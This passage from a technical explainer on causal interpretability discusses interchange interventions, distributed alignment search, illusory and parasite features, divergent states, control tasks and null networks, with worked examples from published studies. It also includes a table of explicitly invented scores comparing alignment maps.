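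That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to unit length, the swap gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore fails to distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point.

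Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that was right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as finding nothing. They add that the preference measure can be misleading, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as removing half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it changes few answers on its own.

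In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction has no chance to generalise, and that its success supports only a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

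The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they too found the signal in the residual stream at layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%, and almost nothing in the feed-forward part. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation and that a rotated view of the three-neuron network makes the illusory direction look genuine. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking a feature's role by more than its effect on the output.

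A joint intervention helps show what Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about. If the illusory direction and neuron 3 both held the input, setting both to their values for the source input 5 should give an output of 5. Instead, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 5) and the output is 9. Wu and colleagues note that the network can be seen as computing x − x + x. This causal model predicts the result, since changing the two positive copies to 5 and leaving the negative one at 1 gives 5 − 1 + 5 = 9. The joint test therefore rejects the simpler causal model but not the one from Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues would still doubt that large networks contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and the result with random weights supports them.

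Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features, without relying on the null space. Their discriminative direction can hold information that the network uses for something else, such as gender, which matters for pronouns. They object that the map joins two things that are causally unrelated in the network. Showing that null-space components are normal does not answer this objection. The objection's weakness is that they have no general definition of "causally unrelated". They can rely on English grammar for gender and verb number, but for the carry they have to rely on the experiments.

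### States that no input produces

Each of these features works by moving the network into a state that its inputs would not produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem for interventions in general. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution for the value that the intervention is meant to set.

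Swaps can easily produce states outside the natural set. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a state 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps are guaranteed to stay within a set of states only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. They also found measurable divergence from natural states in practice after adding average differences between groups, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping blocks from Boundless DAS.

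Divergence can be harmless when it lies in the null space of the later layers, or when those layers don't depend on a variable's exact value. For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of one variable, but its size normally rises with a second variable. A swap could pair a small value of the first with a large value of the second, a combination no input produces, and the output would still be correct because the sign is the same. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence matters depends on the researcher's claim. The divergence in this example is harmless if the researcher claims only to have found the two variables.

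The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one of the paper's examples, three hidden neurons feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate neuron 1 or neuron 2. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input of class B also produces a positive score, but through neuron 3, which no natural input activates. The intervention therefore gives the right output without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

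A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In a version of the example with an added context signal, the same altered state gave class A when the signal was below 0.75 and class C when it was above. Without the intervention, a signal below 1 never produces class C. Isolation tests can detect some such changes because they repeat a swap under different questions, but no finite set of questions covers every context.

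### Divergence in joint tests

Joint interventions probably make divergence more common because they combine parts of more inputs. If a researcher takes the country from Tokyo and the language from Cairo, the network has to process an Arabic-speaking city in Japan. This combination could activate a neuron that never responds to real cities, which could disrupt the answer and make the joint test fail even if both blocks are exactly right.

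The same problem can affect a single swap. Ones digits that add up to 11 always produce a carry, so a state with that sum and no carry never occurs naturally. A swap that removes the carry creates such a state, unless the network has already reduced the sum to its last digit. A genuine carry variable could therefore fail a test that a spurious feature passes.

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the map to keep altered states close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average their activations to get a target h*. If ĥ is the state after the swap, the additional loss is

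½ · ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They add this to the usual DAS loss with an adjustable weight. In the price-comparison task that earlier work used for Boundless DAS, small weights reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tried penalising divergence only within the variables' blocks, and trained with this loss alone. Their data were artificial activations with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training with this loss gave a divergence of 0.007 along the meaningful dimensions, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour, and IIA was above 99% for both. The new maps also worked better on classes outside the training set. In a linear regression over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. These results are encouraging, but the setting was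 very simple. They warn that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

The loss might discourage some parasites. In the gender example, the target for a swap from "the woman" would be the average state for feminine subjects, (1, −1), but the swap produces (1, 2). A cruder check, which only tests whether a state resembles any natural state, could miss the problem because (1, 2) might be an ordinary state for "the women". As Sutter and colleagues note, a parasite can move the network to a state that it does visit, but on the wrong inputs.

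The remedy is harder to apply to many joint interventions because it needs natural inputs with the required combination of values. Grant and colleagues had to generate such inputs for the Boundless DAS experiment. Inputs about real cities can't provide a combination like an Arabic-speaking city in Japan, because no such city exists.

A researcher can instead compare joint swaps whose results match real cities with swaps whose results don't. Taking the country from Zurich and the language from Lyon gives a French-speaking city in Switzerland, such as Geneva. If these swaps succeed and the impossible combinations fail, divergence plausibly explains the failures. If both kinds fail equally often, the blocks are more likely to be the cause. In hierarchical equality, every combination of the two truth values occurs naturally, so an impossible combination cannot explain a failure there.

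## Using the checks to compare maps of different power

Suppose a rotation reaches an IIA of 70% for some variable and a non-linear map reaches 95%. The language model may store the variable in a curved form that no rotation can isolate, or the non-linear map may have produced the extra correct answers itself. More swaps of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher can help tell them apart by scoring both maps on interventions neither was trained on, and by measuring how easily each kind of map fits a false hypothesis.

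### The procedure

1. Write down the causal graph. For each variable, list the answers that a swap should change and the answers it should leave alone. Joshi and colleagues recommend that a claim of this kind specify the quantity it concerns, the class of interventions, and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a block size, use the same ones for both maps, and leave a remainder.
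3. Train both maps on the same single swaps, with no joint swaps.
4. Keep some attributes, some entities and some pairs of source values out of training.
5. Report the cause score, the isolation score and joint accuracy separately, beside a baseline that changes nothing and one that replaces everything.
6. Repeat the whole search on randomly initialised copies of the network, and again with a causal model that is known to be false.

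A single swap can create a pair of source values that the researcher wants to hold out. For example, copying Tokyo's country into a run on Cairo combines Japan with Arabic. To hold out that pair, the researcher has to drop every training swap that would create it, then test it in a joint swap on a third city.

### Control tasks

The false causal model in step 6 comes from work on probes, which are classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from activation vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this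 control task. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and almost 22 points higher on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer removed much of the memorising and barely lowered its score on the real tags.

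*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts control tasks to interventions. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, and each method must supply a single direction to swap along. In one task, a swap from a masculine to a feminine subject should make the model more likely to output "she" than "he". In the control version, the same swap should make it more likely to output "give" than "dog".

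The effect of a swap is the change in the log-odds of the intended answer. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 9.95, against 3.42 for a direction taken from a linear probe. Selectivity, which is this effect minus the effect on the control task, was 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probe. (The probe's selectivity is higher than its effect because some of its swaps made the control task's arbitrary answer less likely.) DAS was more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models. DAS learned just one direction here. Since even such a restricted linear map can force answers, the rotation needs the controls too.

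*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their tags are random, which makes a pure memoriser the best model for them. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. A map could therefore do badly on the control because it memorises poorly, but still fit a simple false rule. A better false causal model has a regular rule, such as the carry that adds 3 instead of 10, which a linear map fitted in Sutter and colleagues' work on parasite features. It should also agree with the network's behaviour when nobody intervenes.

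A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will succeed in a patching experiment. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels. A researcher who suspects that an alignment map detects the question could similarly shuffle the expected answers among pairs that share a question.

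### Null networks

The case for testing on random networks comes from statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability methods need a similar check, in which researchers run the entire analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. If they use B such null networks, the p-value is

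p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

In one of the paper's examples, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. The words themselves carry much of the sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. Guessing is an equally weak baseline for IIA, since Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps can exceed 80% on random networks.

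The paper lists other nulls, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Random rotations don't work as a null for a map that learns a rotation if the researcher only re-expresses the activations and retrains the map, because the map can learn to undo the change. A fully random language model hasn't been trained to output French as the language spoken in Paris, so an isolation test has no correct answer to preserve. Cause and joint scores are still meaningful for a random model, but the false causal model is a better control for isolation because it uses the trained network.

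*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that adding interventions to a test can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. This supports testing isolation and joint swaps as well as single swaps. But if the researcher allows every invertible map, the theorem about unrestricted maps implies that false explanations will remain no matter how many interventions the test includes. So the researcher also has to limit the maps, and the controls help show where the limit should be.

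### A search for the carry

Held-out tests are informative about generalisation only if the map worked to begin with. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while the model wrote out its working for four-digit additions. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which changing the carry into one column should change that column's digit and no other. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among the trained maps and 64 held-out pairs for the final test. The table covers a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning and the final model, which had further training, including reinforcement learning.

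| Measure | Fine-tuned checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer as predicted, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Whole answer as predicted, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

A map that changes nothing would preserve the other digits every time, so the final model's 90.3% is weak evidence of isolation. In the fine-tuned checkpoint, the swap often damaged the other digits and almost never changed the target digit. Both blocks took up about half of the vector. The 12.5% comes from only 64 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 6% to 23%.

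The scores on the tuning pairs were about as low, so the search had not found a map that worked even for those pairs. Dalton notes that the null result is consistent with several explanations: the carry may be spread over several places or stored non-linearly, the search may have looked in the wrong place or trained badly, or the model may not use a carry in the assumed form.

A researcher might respond by trying a more expressive map, but it would be useful to check first whether replacing the full vectors works. Dalton ran a version of this check at layer 27, although the selected DAS blocks were at layer 7. Replacing the full vectors at the eight tokens before the target column never gave the predicted answer on 64 separate pairs. The average effect on the target digit was close to zero, and the other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases. Those vectors therefore probably do not carry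 the variable in a form that later layers use, so if a powerful map succeeded there, the map itself would probably be supplying the answer.

### Two ways of adding months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested their causal model with a kind of swap that the maps had not been trained on. They wanted to know how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama might add around a circle of twelve months and get February, the second month, directly, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

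They trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, with blocks of at most 16 coordinates. At layer 18, IIA was 93.4% for the starting month's block, 97.5% for the block encoding the number of months to add, and 85.2% for the resulting month's block. The last score is weak evidence by itself, because overwriting everything would produce the same answer.

The stronger test copied a result from one task into a prompt for another. If the model uses ordinary addition, copying the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14, while addition on a circle would presumably give 2. The model gave the ordinary sum in more than 60% of cases, including answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap produced the right sum 63% of the time. In the other direction, copying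 the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt should give February, which is neither the source's answer nor the base's. Swaps from addition succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Merely copying the source's answer would fail this test for months and weekdays, but could sometimes pass for hours, where the expected answer can be the source's own number.

The ordinary train–test split was less demanding. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 random pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, so the same months and numbers appeared in both sets. For weekdays, the model answered only about 70 of the 98 prompts correctly. Those prompts form about 4,900 ordered pairs, and the training set could contain up to 73% of them. Holding out particular months or numbers would have been a stricter test.

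Weekdays also show why it helps to fix the causal model first. Feucht and colleagues initially counted Monday as 1, but the swaps into addition fitted better with Monday as 5. They then used the new numbering to predict swaps in the opposite direction, with reasonable success, which is a fair test of a revised hypothesis. But for a later steering experiment, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. They acknowledge that this part is messy and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

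A joint test would suit this setup. A researcher could take April from one source and "five months" from another, then check whether the model answers "September" whatever the base prompt asks. The two blocks use only 16 of the 4,096 coordinates, so the other 4,080 could easily interfere if they also hold the base's month or number.

### Three maps with invented scores

The next table shows invented scores for a language model that correctly gives the country and language of every test city. The cities in each pair share no attribute values. The behaviour-fitting map is expressive and was trained only on prompts about the swapped attribute. The last map is equally expressive, but was also trained on joint swaps and on isolation prompts for every attribute.

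Joint accuracy is the share of joint swaps after which both the country and language answers are correct. In the baseline that replaces everything, the second source overwrites the first. The last two columns give the cause score of a new map of the same kind, trained on the control and tested on familiar cities in new sentences. The false causal model replaces the source's country with the next one in the alphabet, so a swap from Tokyo should give "Jordan".

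| Map (invented scores, %) | Cause | Isolation | Joint | Cause, false model | Cause, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful rotation | 90 | 92 | 82 | 4 | 2 |
| Behaviour-fitting map | 97 | 35 | 20 | 93 | 90 |
| Map trained on every check | 96 | 94 | 91 | 92 | 88 |

The behaviour-fitting map would rank above the rotation on the cause score alone, but the two maps differ clearly in isolation and joint accuracy. The rotation's joint accuracy of 82% is about what we would expect if its errors were independent.

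The map trained on every check beats the rotation on all three, so those scores give no reason to doubt it. Only the controls give a reason to trust it less than the rotation. They show that this kind of map can fit a false rule and a random network almost as well as the real hypothesis, which makes its high scores weak evidence that the map is right but doesn't show that it is wrong.

The researcher could then make the expressive map smaller until it no longer fits the false model, as Hewitt and Liang did with their probes. If the smaller map still beats the rotation on attributes and joint swaps that it was not trained on, a non-linear representation is a plausible explanation. If its advantage disappears, the rotation is the better choice. A rotation that does well on the first three columns still has to be tested on the last two, because parasite features can pass the first three even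 with a linear map.

### Data and computation

The extra tests need more examples but no further training. The causal model supplies the expected answers for joint swaps, and about 1,000 test pairs are enough to measure a score of 90% to within two percentage points. Labels can take more work to produce when the answers do not come from a template, but Muratore and Mathis's method avoids this extra work.

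The null networks require the most computation, because the researcher has to train a new map on each one. Comparing two kinds of map on the real hypothesis, one false model and 20 random networks takes 44 searches per variable, even at one layer and one block size. In a full sweep, Feucht and colleagues tried two positions in each of 32 layers and at least eight block sizes for each of three variables, which comes to at least 1,536 searches for the month task alone. Repeating that sweep on 20 random networks would take at least another 30,720.

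Choosing the layer on the real network and then testing the random networks only at that layer would take less compute, but it would be unfair because the real network would get the best of many attempts and each random network only one. Choosing the layer in advance, from earlier work or a different task, avoids this. Running the false causal model first also makes sense, since it adds only one search for each kind of map. If the expressive map fits the false model, the researcher can shrink the map before running the random networks.
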